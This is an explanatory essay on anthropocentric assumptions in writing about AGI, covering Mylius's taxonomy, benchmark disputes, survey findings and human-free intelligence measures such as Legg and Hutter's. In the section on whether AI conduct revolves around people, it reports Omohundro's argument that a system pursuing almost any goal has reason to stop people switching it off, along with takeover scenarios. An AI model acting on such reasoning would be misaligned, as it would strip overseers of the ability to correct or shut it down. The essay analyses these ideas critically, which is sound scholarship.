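# Anthropocentric assumptions in discussions of AGI and how to bring them out before analysis begins

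## What makes an assumption anthropocentric?

An anthropocentric assumption is a premise that takes human beings as the reference point, the lasting centre or the privileged case. The word comes from the Greek for "human being" and "centre". Environmental philosophers have mainly used it to criticise people who treat nature as existing for human benefit, but philosophers and computer scientists now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much writing about advanced AI assumes that human ability is the measure of intelligence, that people will remain in charge, or that only human interests count. Some of these premises may be true, and some express values that their holders would gladly defend, so calling a premise anthropocentric does not show that it is mistaken.

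Writers often leave such premises out. For example, a writer might argue that a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, cannot do a certain kind of reasoning because it fails a test of it that most adults pass. This conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that a test which reveals a missing ability in people also reveals one in a machine. A reader can find the premise by supposing that the model failed the test but has the ability, and then asking what would rule this out.

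In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a dispute of this kind. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores dropped, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting along the alphabet, which language models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter, while a person can look back at the page. Whoever is right, the two sides disagree about the missing premise.

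Critics of anthropocentrism also leave premises unstated. Droz (2022), in *Anthropocentrism as the scapegoat of the environmental crisis*, reviewed 351 articles and books in five languages. Most of the critical ones blamed anthropocentrism for the environmental crisis or other harms, but none set out the argument for this claim. Droz reconstructed it line by line and judged each premise and each inference open to debate.

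### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold at roughly the level of the median human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual domain. *From AGI to ASI* requires it to outperform large groups of human experts as well as individuals.

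Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the intended goals or values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition in which the intentions are those of the AI's human creators or operators. Since scientists do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, most researchers in practice work only on behaviour. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that its interests give others reasons to act. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an animal has moral status if its suffering is a reason not to hurt it, whatever the effect on anyone else.

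The usual definitions of the first three terms mention people, but the definition of moral status does not. Mentioning people in a definition makes them a reference point. This doesn't make the definition wrong, but a reader may forget that someone chose that reference point.

### Mylius's taxonomy

In *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, the political philosopher Ben Mylius separates three meanings of "anthropocentrism" that environmental philosophers had conflated. He applies them to paradigms, meaning connected sets of assumptions, methods and standards of evidence. A paradigm is perceptually anthropocentric if it draws on information received through human senses. Every human paradigm does, since even a microscope image has to be seen by a person. A paradigm is descriptively anthropocentric if it begins from humans, centres on them or uses them as its reference point. It is normatively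 anthropocentric if it privileges humans, either by narrowing what people inquire into or by asserting that humans come first.

Mylius compares descriptive anthropocentrism to astronomy, where an astronomer can put the sun at the centre of a model without believing that it is the most valuable thing in the universe. He distinguishes five forms of descriptive anthropocentrism and allows that there may be more. His examples come from fields such as anatomy, law and linguistics, but each form has a counterpart in thinking about AI.

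Omission means studying people, or a human institution, without their surroundings. Mylius compares this to an engineer calculating a truck's speed while ignoring wind and friction. The simplification does no harm until somebody needs a precise answer or forgets that these factors were left out. The glossary entry on alignment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an example. It refers to human intentions, values or norms, and its examples of whose values might count are developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole, but not animals or AI systems. That may suit a report written for policymakers, and the same glossary mentions animals and plants under biosecurity. The omission would matter to a reader who took the entry as a complete list of the interests that an aligned system should serve.

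Funnelling moves from the truism that people know the world only through human senses to the claim that nothing exists beyond what people can perceive. Mylius finds it in idealist philosophy, including Kant's. In discussions of AI, people funnel when they count only the steps that a model writes out in readable words as reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that reworks its internal state many times before it produces any text. The researchers gave it a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, in which the speaker "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", without writing out any intermediate steps.

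Mylius thinks extrapolation is perhaps the subtlest form of anthropocentrism. A researcher studies something in humans, names it without the word "human", forgets the restriction, and then concludes that only humans have it. For example, the fact that dogs and birds do not use human language does not show that they use no language. Millière and Rathkopf identify a similar move in AI research, which they call mechanistic chauvinism: denying that a model has a real ability because it works by a different method from the human one. They judge an ability by how general it is, whether or not it resembles the human version. A network might learn a general procedure for addition that no person uses. On their view it can add, because the procedure works on new numbers, whereas a lookup table of memorised sums cannot, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

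In anchoring, people place humanity at the literal centre of the universe or at the end of evolution. Alfred Russel Wallace, Darwin's contemporary, held that evolution stops at the human head. The AI counterpart is the belief that machine ability must level off near the human level because intelligence can go no higher. *From AGI to ASI* shows that a scale need not end there. It places a theoretical limit, "universal AI", beyond superintelligence. Universal AI is an agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence, and it can be defined without reference to human performance.

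The last form, separation, is the inference from a distinctive human trait to the conclusion that humans stand apart from nature. Mylius remarks that nobody draws this conclusion about squid because they squirt ink, yet thinkers have drawn it about humans from speech, laughter and opposable thumbs. In discussions of AI, a definition can create the separation. If somebody defines understanding to include its physical basis in a brain, no computer can understand, and no experiment could show otherwise. Millière and Rathkopf object that this turns an empirical question into a logical one. A philosopher who offers independent reasons for thinking that minds need living tissue is not settling the question by definition, and evidence can bear on those reasons.

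Normative anthropocentrism has a passive and an active form. In the passive form, a starting point limits the questions researchers ask later, and Mylius holds that every descriptively anthropocentric paradigm does this. A linguist who treats human language as the model of all language will ask how birds communicate without language, and is unlikely to ask what birdsong and speech have in common. Millière and Rathkopf see something similar among AI researchers, who readily suspect that a good score hides a lack of ability but rarely that a bad score hides an ability. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no such help. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the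 people or better. The original comparison could favor humans in this way without anyone believing that humans are superior.

Active normative anthropocentrism consists of claims that humans, or human values, come first, and prescriptions based on those claims. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose work is summarised in *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), describes human-centred AI as a second Copernican revolution that puts humans back at the centre of the technological universe. Mustafa Suleyman presents Microsoft's programme similarly in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). Its purpose, in a phrase quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), is technology "in service of people". Both men state their prescriptions openly, so readers can dispute them, and neither implies that only people matter. Battaglia (2026) uses "anthropocentrism" for that stronger view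 in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, and finds that European AI ethics tends to reaffirm a human-centred framework while paying little attention to the harms people have done in the name of a narrow idea of the human.

### Anthropomorphism is a different error

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that may lack them. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes it as an automatic response that occurs even in technical experts. Mylius treats extrapolation as a near inverse, in which someone denies a machine or an animal a capacity that it has, because the capacity does not take the human form.

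A claim can be anthropomorphic without being anthropocentric, or the reverse. "The chatbot was hurt by the user's rudeness" is anthropomorphic if the chatbot has no feelings, but it does not judge the chatbot by a human standard. "The program cannot really add, because it does not carry digits as a person would" is anthropocentric, but it attributes no human trait to the program. "The model passed the bar exam, so it understands the law as a lawyer does" is both, because the speaker assumes that an exam designed for people measures the same thing in a machine, and then credits the machine with a lawyer's understanding. Hu and Frank avoided both errors when they tested grammar by checking whether a model gave "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Their test does not depend on the model having a humanlike mind or explaining itself as a person might.

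Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, links anthropomorphism with false positives (seeing an ability that is absent) and anthropocentrism with false negatives (missing one that is present). The pairing is a useful guide, but the bar exam sentence is an exception, because there a human yardstick helps to produce a false positive. The same practice can also fall under either label. Ibrahim and Cheng list testing models on benchmarks made for humans among the anthropomorphic assumptions, while Millière and Rathkopf would call it anthropocentric if nobody had justified the human standard. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating one bias as the cure for the other. A researcher tired of inflated claims about chatbots may start to discount every success, which is no more impartial.

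### Facts, values and starting points

The common statement that "human-level AI is the event to prepare for" can rest on three different premises. The speaker may be making a factual claim that machines will reach human level in most abilities at about the same time, so there will be one recognisable event. The speaker may instead be expressing a value commitment, that preparation matters because of what will happen to people. Or the speaker may be using human level only as a starting point for thinking, because it is a familiar mark on the scale.

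Once somebody has stated the premise, the way to assess it depends on whether it is read as a factual claim, a value commitment or a starting point. Evidence can confirm or refute a factual claim. The holder of a value commitment, which evidence alone cannot refute, should give reasons for it and apply it with some consistency to other cases. A starting point is neither true nor false, so it makes sense to ask whether it suits the purpose, try another and see what changes, and hold it provisionally.

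An anthropocentric assumption can be a factual claim or a value judgement, and the two need different arguments. The political theorist Tim Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, points out that the mistake of seeing humans as the centre of the world is logically independent of the view that only human interests count. Astronomy and evolutionary biology count against the first, but critics of the second need a separate argument. Conversely, a strong wish that people should stay in charge of AI is no evidence that they will.

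### The human standpoint and what it excuses

Nobody can inspect the world from outside human senses and concepts. Mylius extends the philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that there is no "view from nowhere" by adding that there is no "view from nobody" either. Droz agrees but thinks this implies nothing about how people ought to act. Ye (2025), in *Anthropocentrism*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse: people cannot avoid thinking with human cognitive tools, and those tools can mislead them, which they can remedy.

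Ye's example is the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-recognition by using its reflection to notice a mark on its own body. Many intelligent animals fail it. Alexandra Horowitz gave dogs a version based on smell, and the dogs told their own altered scent apart from other scents, which suggests some form of self-recognition. Humans devised both tests, starting from a human idea of self-recognition. Even from that human standpoint, Horowitz could see that failing the mirror test doesn't prove an animal lacks self-recognition, because she noticed that dogs rely on smell.

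Hayward makes the corresponding case in ethics. He argues that people cannot help thinking as people and that, like other beings, they have legitimate interests and no reason not to pursue them. Caring about one's own kind may even be a condition of treating other kinds decently, and Hayward observes that humans show too little concern for other humans rather than too much. He criticizes two narrower faults instead. Speciesism is arbitrary discrimination on the basis of species. Human chauvinism is the habit of specifying the relevant differences so that humans always come out ahead. The sign of it is that the definition changes whenever a nonhuman looks likely to meet it, though Hayward admits that this can be hard to tell from honest refinement. He considers neither fault inevitable, writing that a white man cannot help seeing the world with a white man's eyes, but that this does not mean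 he cannot help being racist.

Hayward concluded that debates about environmental values would go better without the word "anthropocentrism", because readers take it as an objection to caring about people. That is a fair complaint about using the word as an accusation, but a much weaker one about using it as a neutral description, which Mylius compares to calling a model of the planets heliocentric.

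Hayward disagrees with Mylius's claim that a descriptively anthropocentric paradigm can lead only to an anthropocentric ethics. He accepts that human features must serve as the benchmark, since a value unrelated to anything humans already recognise could not guide anyone's action. But he thinks that people who apply the benchmark consistently may have to put another creature's vital interest above a trivial interest of their own. Hayward seems right about this. Someone who starts from human pain, learns that fish feel pain too and gives up angling has put the interests of fish above a human pleasure. Mylius's worry still applies to beings whose good resembles nothing in human life. Hayward concedes that people could not give such beings meaningful moral consideration, and if AI systems ever have interests, some of those systems might be beings of this kind.

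## Which assumptions about humans go unstated, and how common are they?

Nine anthropocentric premises recur in writing about advanced AI. Some put people at the centre of events, others treat present human arrangements as permanent, and others give humans a special status. The table states each premise as a claim that someone could deny, beside a short quotation that relies on it. All the quotations appear in two surveys with opposing views of AI risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect and answer arguments against worrying about AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review academic papers on existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it, and judge much of this work speculative.

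| Group | Premise | Quotation that relies on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Human performance is the natural measure of intelligence. | A superintelligence "could significantly outperform every possible human in all cognitive domains" | Torres, in Bareis and colleagues |
| Centrality | People are the actors, and AI is their tool or their opponent. | AI systems are "artefacts built by human beings for very specific purposes" | A sceptic, in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
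| Centrality | What AI does will revolve around people. | "shut them off if they get murderous thoughts" | Michio Kaku, in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
| Permanence | People will keep final control over AI. | "it is humans who will decide what they do" | A sceptic, in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
| Permanence | Wages, property and states will persist. | Society has "checks and balances" that stop AI from taking control | Facebook's head of AI, in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
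| Permanence | *Homo sapiens* as it now is will remain the bearer of civilisation. | "risk loss of control of our civilization" | Future of Life Institute, in Bareis and colleagues |
| Special status | Only human interests count. | An AI's goals should lead to "behaviors consistent with human well-being" | A safety advocate, in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
| Special status | Human values are the right target for AI. | Humanity should pass on "what is the best in the human species" | Lavazza and Vilaça, in Bareis and colleagues |
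| Special status | Consciousness or understanding needs something that machines cannot have. | Only humans can have "experience, wisdom, judgment, and even humor" | A sceptic, in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |

A sentence can rely on a premise that its author would reject if asked. A writer who wants "behaviors consistent with human well-being" may care a great deal about animals. The sentence assumes that animals don't matter if human well-being is the whole test, but not if it is one test among several. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, used the words in the table in a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. The letter warns that nonhuman minds might replace people, so the institute did not assume that humans are safe. It did assume that civilisation belongs to present-day humans unless AI takes it away. Other people hope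 that present-day humans will have different successors, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote one who asks "Wouldn't we like to evolve beyond humanity?"

A writer can also deny one of the nine premises while relying on another. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that *Homo sapiens* may die out and propose humanoid robots as "heirs", but they want the robots to copy human characteristics. Bajgar and Horenovsky, whose paper Bareis and colleagues also reviewed, would base long-term AI safety on rights such as life, security and property. Their proposal does not depend on an AI's intelligence or how it compares with a person, but it assumes that some present institutions will last, because a right to property needs owners and somebody to enforce it.

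Whether human ability is a sound measure, whether people will keep control and whether humans should come first are separate questions, each with its own evidence and arguments.

In 2023, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy coined the term "negative anthropocentricism" for the last premise in the table. It covers arguments that some quality belongs only to humans and that no machine can have it. The sceptics they had in mind often went on to conclude that AI could not be dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply, among other things, that the missing quality may be irrelevant to the danger. Few safety researchers, for example, worry about whether a superintelligence will have a good sense of humour. The term is narrow, since it covers only claims about what machines lack, and they presented it as a mistake that sceptics make. People who fear AI also rely on human-centred premises, and they share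 one of these with the sceptics.

### Will AI's conduct revolve around people?

Pessimists and optimists often both assume that an advanced AI's behavior will center on people. Pessimists expect it to hate people or want to rule them, while optimists expect it to serve people, need them or find them interesting. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote or describe examples of each, all from 2023 or earlier.

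The physicist Michio Kaku suggested that once robots can plan about as well as a monkey, engineers should put a chip in their brains to shut them off if they begin to think of murder. Elon Musk said he was not sure he would want to hold the kill switch for a very powerful AI, "because you'd be the first thing it kills". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also describe an extreme scenario in which a superintelligence replaces humanity as the smartest being on the planet and so becomes the dominant species.

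Hopeful writers expect AI to take a kind interest in people. Some extrapolate from history, arguing that humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced, so a superintelligence should be benevolent. One compares its arrival to a child leaving home while the parents "tearfully wave goodbye". In what Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call the "zoo scenario", a superintelligence keeps people because it wants to preserve their diversity. Another writer argues that automatic translators will always let "stupid humans" talk easily with a superintelligence. A more sober argument is that AI will continue to need people, because algorithms handle unusual circumstances badly and someone has to oversee decisions that the algorithms cannot explain.

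The translation argument depends on the unstated premise that the superintelligence will want to talk with people. Suppose translation works perfectly, but the superintelligence has no use for conversation with people. Then everything the writer says about translators would be true, and people still could not talk with it.

The argument from history depends on more than one unstated assumption. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that an AI will become more ethical as it becomes more intelligent only if moral truths exist, the AI can know them, and knowing them motivates it to act. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. Even if all of them hold, an AI that acts on moral truths might not put people at the centre of its concern, since it may have many other beings to consider.

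The psychologist Steven Pinker uses similar reasoning against the fearful version. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, adds that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and asks why clever robots would want to enslave their masters. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the optimists with nearly the same point, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis counts against expecting either hatred or compassion from intelligence alone. An AI might care about something else entirely and affect people only incidentally, as engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir affect the voles living there.

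Such an AI could still be dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. On this reasoning, Musk's worry does not require an AI with any feelings about people, since whoever holds the switch is an obstacle. The claim that an AI's goals will be about people is easy to confuse with the claim that people will be in its way or useful to it. Many fears about AI depend only on the second claim. The zoo scenario depends on the first, because it requires a superintelligence that singles out humans, from everything it might preserve, as worth keeping. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that the scenario is anthropomorphic, but singling out humans in this way also makes it anthropocentric.

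The premise has some merit. People build AI systems, supply their chips and electricity, write much of the text they learn from and give them their instructions. A chatbot's conduct does revolve around its user, because its developers trained it to respond to users. Alignment researchers also hope to make concern for people part of what later systems pursue. If they succeed, the hopeful version of the premise will be true because of their work, so an analysis cannot assume it from the start. The premise therefore seems a fair default for AI that people train, supply and direct, but it is a poor one for a superintelligence that no longer depends on them, which is the kind of system most of the quoted writers had in mind.

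### How often do writers rely on these premises?

Nobody seems to have counted all nine assumptions across the literature. The review by Bareis and colleagues comes closest to a systematic reading. On 27 September 2024, they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" in combination with AI, as well as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI". The search returned 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. They read the abstracts, kept 110 items for full assessment, and then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and coded how it defined AI and risk, how it treated time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

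Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans and present the comparison as a contest. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, remains a popular reference point. Authors also measure progress by games such as chess and Go, where a machine plays against a human champion. Bareis and colleagues see the same rivalry in the name of a widely used test for language models, Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers had earlier called Humanity's Last Stand. They add that the comparison also leads authors to describe humans as if they were machines, once memory, planning and reasoning become items on an engineering checklist.

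These findings bear directly on two premises in the table: that human performance measures intelligence, and that AI is a tool or an opponent. The reviewers mostly write of "anthropomorphisation", and they find papers that credit machines with self-awareness or a fear of death. However, using humans as the standard for intelligence is anthropocentric rather than anthropomorphic.

The other main finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the conditions on which AI development depends, such as investment, access to chips, ownership of data centres and politics. Most present AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities simply grow. Bareis and colleagues name a few exceptions. Thorstad argues that physical limits and scarce resources will slow the growth of machine intelligence. Leggett compares uncontrolled AI to the corporate economy, which he thinks already manipulates individuals better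 than any human could, in pursuit of a return on capital. If Leggett is right, the assumption that people are the actors was already doubtful before language models existed.

Leaving out social conditions is weaker evidence that an author assumes they are permanent. An author who never mentions wages, property or the state may assume they will stay as they are, or may think them irrelevant to whether a machine can escape control. The reviewers complained that authors ignore obstacles to AI's growth, but did not ask whether authors expect present institutions to survive that growth.

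The review is a limited guide to how common these assumptions are. It reports its findings in phrases such as "many papers" and "a considerable proportion", without counts, so readers can't calculate a rate. The search predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 and the writing about them. It covers only English-language papers focused on existential risk, so it leaves out most work on jobs, law or everyday use, where different premises may dominate. It also excludes the blogs, books and commentaries where much of the debate takes place.

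The reviewers are also critics of the field. They call some authors' confidence "quasi-messianic" and conclude that the futures in question are mostly "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that it would be nice to have. A more sympathetic team might have coded the same papers differently. For example, the reviewers list moral concern for machines among the field's speculative assumptions. They grant that the debate over machine consciousness is unresolved, but a reader who thinks machine consciousness is likely could suspect the reviewers of relying on the last premise in the table.

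Researchers have counted how often discussions assume that only human interests matter, or at least how often they don't mention other interests. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2021 paper *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* checked four collections for any attention to nonhumans.

| Collection | Items with no attention to nonhumans | Share |
|---|---|---|
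| Statements of AI ethics principles | 76 of 84 | 90% |
| AGI research and development projects | 40 of 45 | 89% |
| Chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| Chapters of the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 13 of 17 | 76% |

The two books gave dedicated attention to no nonhumans except AI systems. Silence on this scale shows that authors seldom raise the question of whether nonhumans count, but not that they would say only humans do. Someone drafting principles for a hospital's software may have had no reason to mention animals.

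### Why such premises come easily

Psychologists have studied a similar habit in how people think about living things. In *Relations between Intuitive Biological Thinking and Biological Misconceptions*, Coley and Tanner (2015) proposed that many mistakes in biology come from three intuitive ways of thinking. In anthropocentric thinking, people understand other species by comparing them to humans. In teleological thinking, they explain a trait by its purpose, and in essentialist thinking, they trace visible features to a hidden inner nature. The belief that "plants get food from the soil" is an anthropocentric mistake. People take in food from outside and assume that plants do too, but plants make their own food using sunlight.

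Coley and Tanner gave 137 undergraduates six false statements, having linked each one in advance to one of the three ways of thinking. According to Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science*, 69 of the students were biology majors and 68 were not, and both groups had earned credit in advanced high-school courses. The students rated their agreement with each statement and explained their reasons in writing. 93% of the biology majors and 98% of the others agreed with at least one false statement. These percentages cover all three ways of thinking, so they do not measure how many students think anthropocentrically.

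In that study, the link between a way of thinking and the matching mistake was stronger among the biology majors, and Tanner suggested that biology teaching might be reinforcing the intuitions. Later work gives less support to this idea. *Relations Between Intuitive Biological Thought and Scientific Misconceptions* (Coley, Betz and colleagues, 2017) measured each way of thinking separately and found similar patterns in majors and non-majors. Anthropocentric thinking predicted anthropocentric mistakes in both groups, but teleological thinking also predicted them.

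The connection between human-centred thinking and mistakes also appears in larger samples. *Relations Between Anthropocentric Thinking and Biological Misconceptions* found it among 212 students at a rural university and 188 at an urban one, with no clear difference between the two groups. *Spontaneous Anthropocentric Language Use in University Students' Explanations of Biological Concepts* analysed answers to open questions on five core topics from 807 students at two American universities. Students who used any of the three kinds of intuitive language agreed more strongly with false statements, and human-centred language accounted for the relationship. These results are all correlations, so they don't show whether the thinking causes the mistakes.

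Teachers also treat humans as the standard case, usually without saying that humans are special. *Cognitive Construal-Consistent Instructor Language in the Undergraduate Biology Classroom* examined transcripts of 90 classes at two American universities, minute by minute. Instructors used humans as an example in about 11% of the minutes with biological content at one university and about 26% at the other. They claimed or strongly implied that humans are exceptional in fewer than 0.5% of those minutes at either university. According to the paper, such language can be useful for teaching and is often accurate. The paper also cites an experiment by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill in which even biology professors were slower and less accurate in confirming that plants are alive than that animals are.

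None of these studies included questions about AI, so extending their findings from biology to AI is an inference. It is somewhat plausible, because people tend to reason about unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and the human mind is the only one they know from the inside. But biologists know whether plants get food from the soil, while most of the nine premises about AI can't be settled yet, so nobody can score beliefs about them as mistakes in the same way. Language models also learn from text that humans wrote, so an analogy with humans may mislead people less often about a language model than about a plant.

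## What follows from measuring machines against humans?

Researchers build one of the nine premises, that human performance is the natural measure of intelligence, into the definition of AGI. But they compare machines with people in different ways, so the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another.

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes levels that compare a system with people who already have the skill in question. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile, with "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" above that. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English.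 A system gets a general rating, such as "Competent AGI", by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI".

The skill a machine needs to be rated "Competent" varies by task because the comparison group changes. Nearly every adult can describe a photograph, so the median describer is an ordinary person, whereas the median person who can do research mathematics is a professional mathematician, because few adults can do it. No human can echolocate as well as a bat, so for that task the scale has hardly anyone to compare a machine with.

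*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares every system with one imagined person, a well-educated adult. It defines what this person can do using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, such as working memory and visual processing, makes each worth 10% of the score, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

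Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Someone who cared only about general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing would score GPT-5 at 29 out of 30.

### A formula without people in it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. They consider an agent intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

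Their formula adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that selects the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
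- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

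An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

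Legg and Hutter's formula does not use humans as the standard, because a person is only one of the possible agents it measures. They call the measure "in no way anthropocentric". They also raise the possibility that a person would not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

However, nobody can compute the score. To find $K(\mu)$, a mathematician would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a given program will stop. The mathematician can therefore show that a description is short, but generally not that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a large random sample of environments, but left the construction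 of such a test to later work.

Legg and Hutter's formula removes humans from the scale, but someone still has to choose a "reference machine", because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice can greatly change an agent's score. AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the top score by definition, scores close to the minimum on a sufficiently unfavourable machine, and any agent that a computer can run scores close to the maximum on a machine picked to suit it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their proof relies on specially constructed machines, so an everyday programming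 language might give sensible rankings, but they saw no agreed way to say which machine is the natural one.

### Is a human scale the only usable one?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects the universal measure and defends a human-centred one. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. Skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because developers can produce it with training data. For example, OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

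Chollet's argument for a human scale starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore be good only at some range of problems, and human intelligence is limited in the same way. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares this to physical fitness: a very fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot function on the surface of Venus. Any measure of intelligence therefore needs a chosen range of tasks. Chollet holds that, for now, researchers can meaningfully assess only the range relevant to humans, and he concludes that a human frame of reference is both legitimate and necessary.

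Chollet states this premise openly, and he also asks test designers to list the knowledge that their tests assume. He asks them to limit it to what he thinks people are born with, such as a sense that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. A test that required knowledge of words, arrows or chess would favour whoever had practised with them.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree that human intelligence is specialised but draw the opposite conclusion. They think it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of generality. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is good compared with other people, but it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better, so he would be a weak player on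 a scale that didn't use humans as the reference. They add that a field which aims only to match people will neglect useful tasks that people cannot do. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans cannot. But this goal still refers to people, both as the performance to beat and as the judges of what is important.

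Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that the brain is general, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the first is about an idealised brain and the second is about real ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, raises a different doubt. It accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

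Chollet seems right that a measure needs a chosen range of tasks, and that nobody would measure success at tasks that matter to no one. But some tasks matter to people even though no person can do them. Nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its chemical sequence, yet the answer matters to medicine and laboratories can check it. If "human-relevant" includes such tasks, Chollet and his critics nearly agree. If it covers only what people can already do, his argument does not support so narrow a scale.

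### Two ways to misread a test

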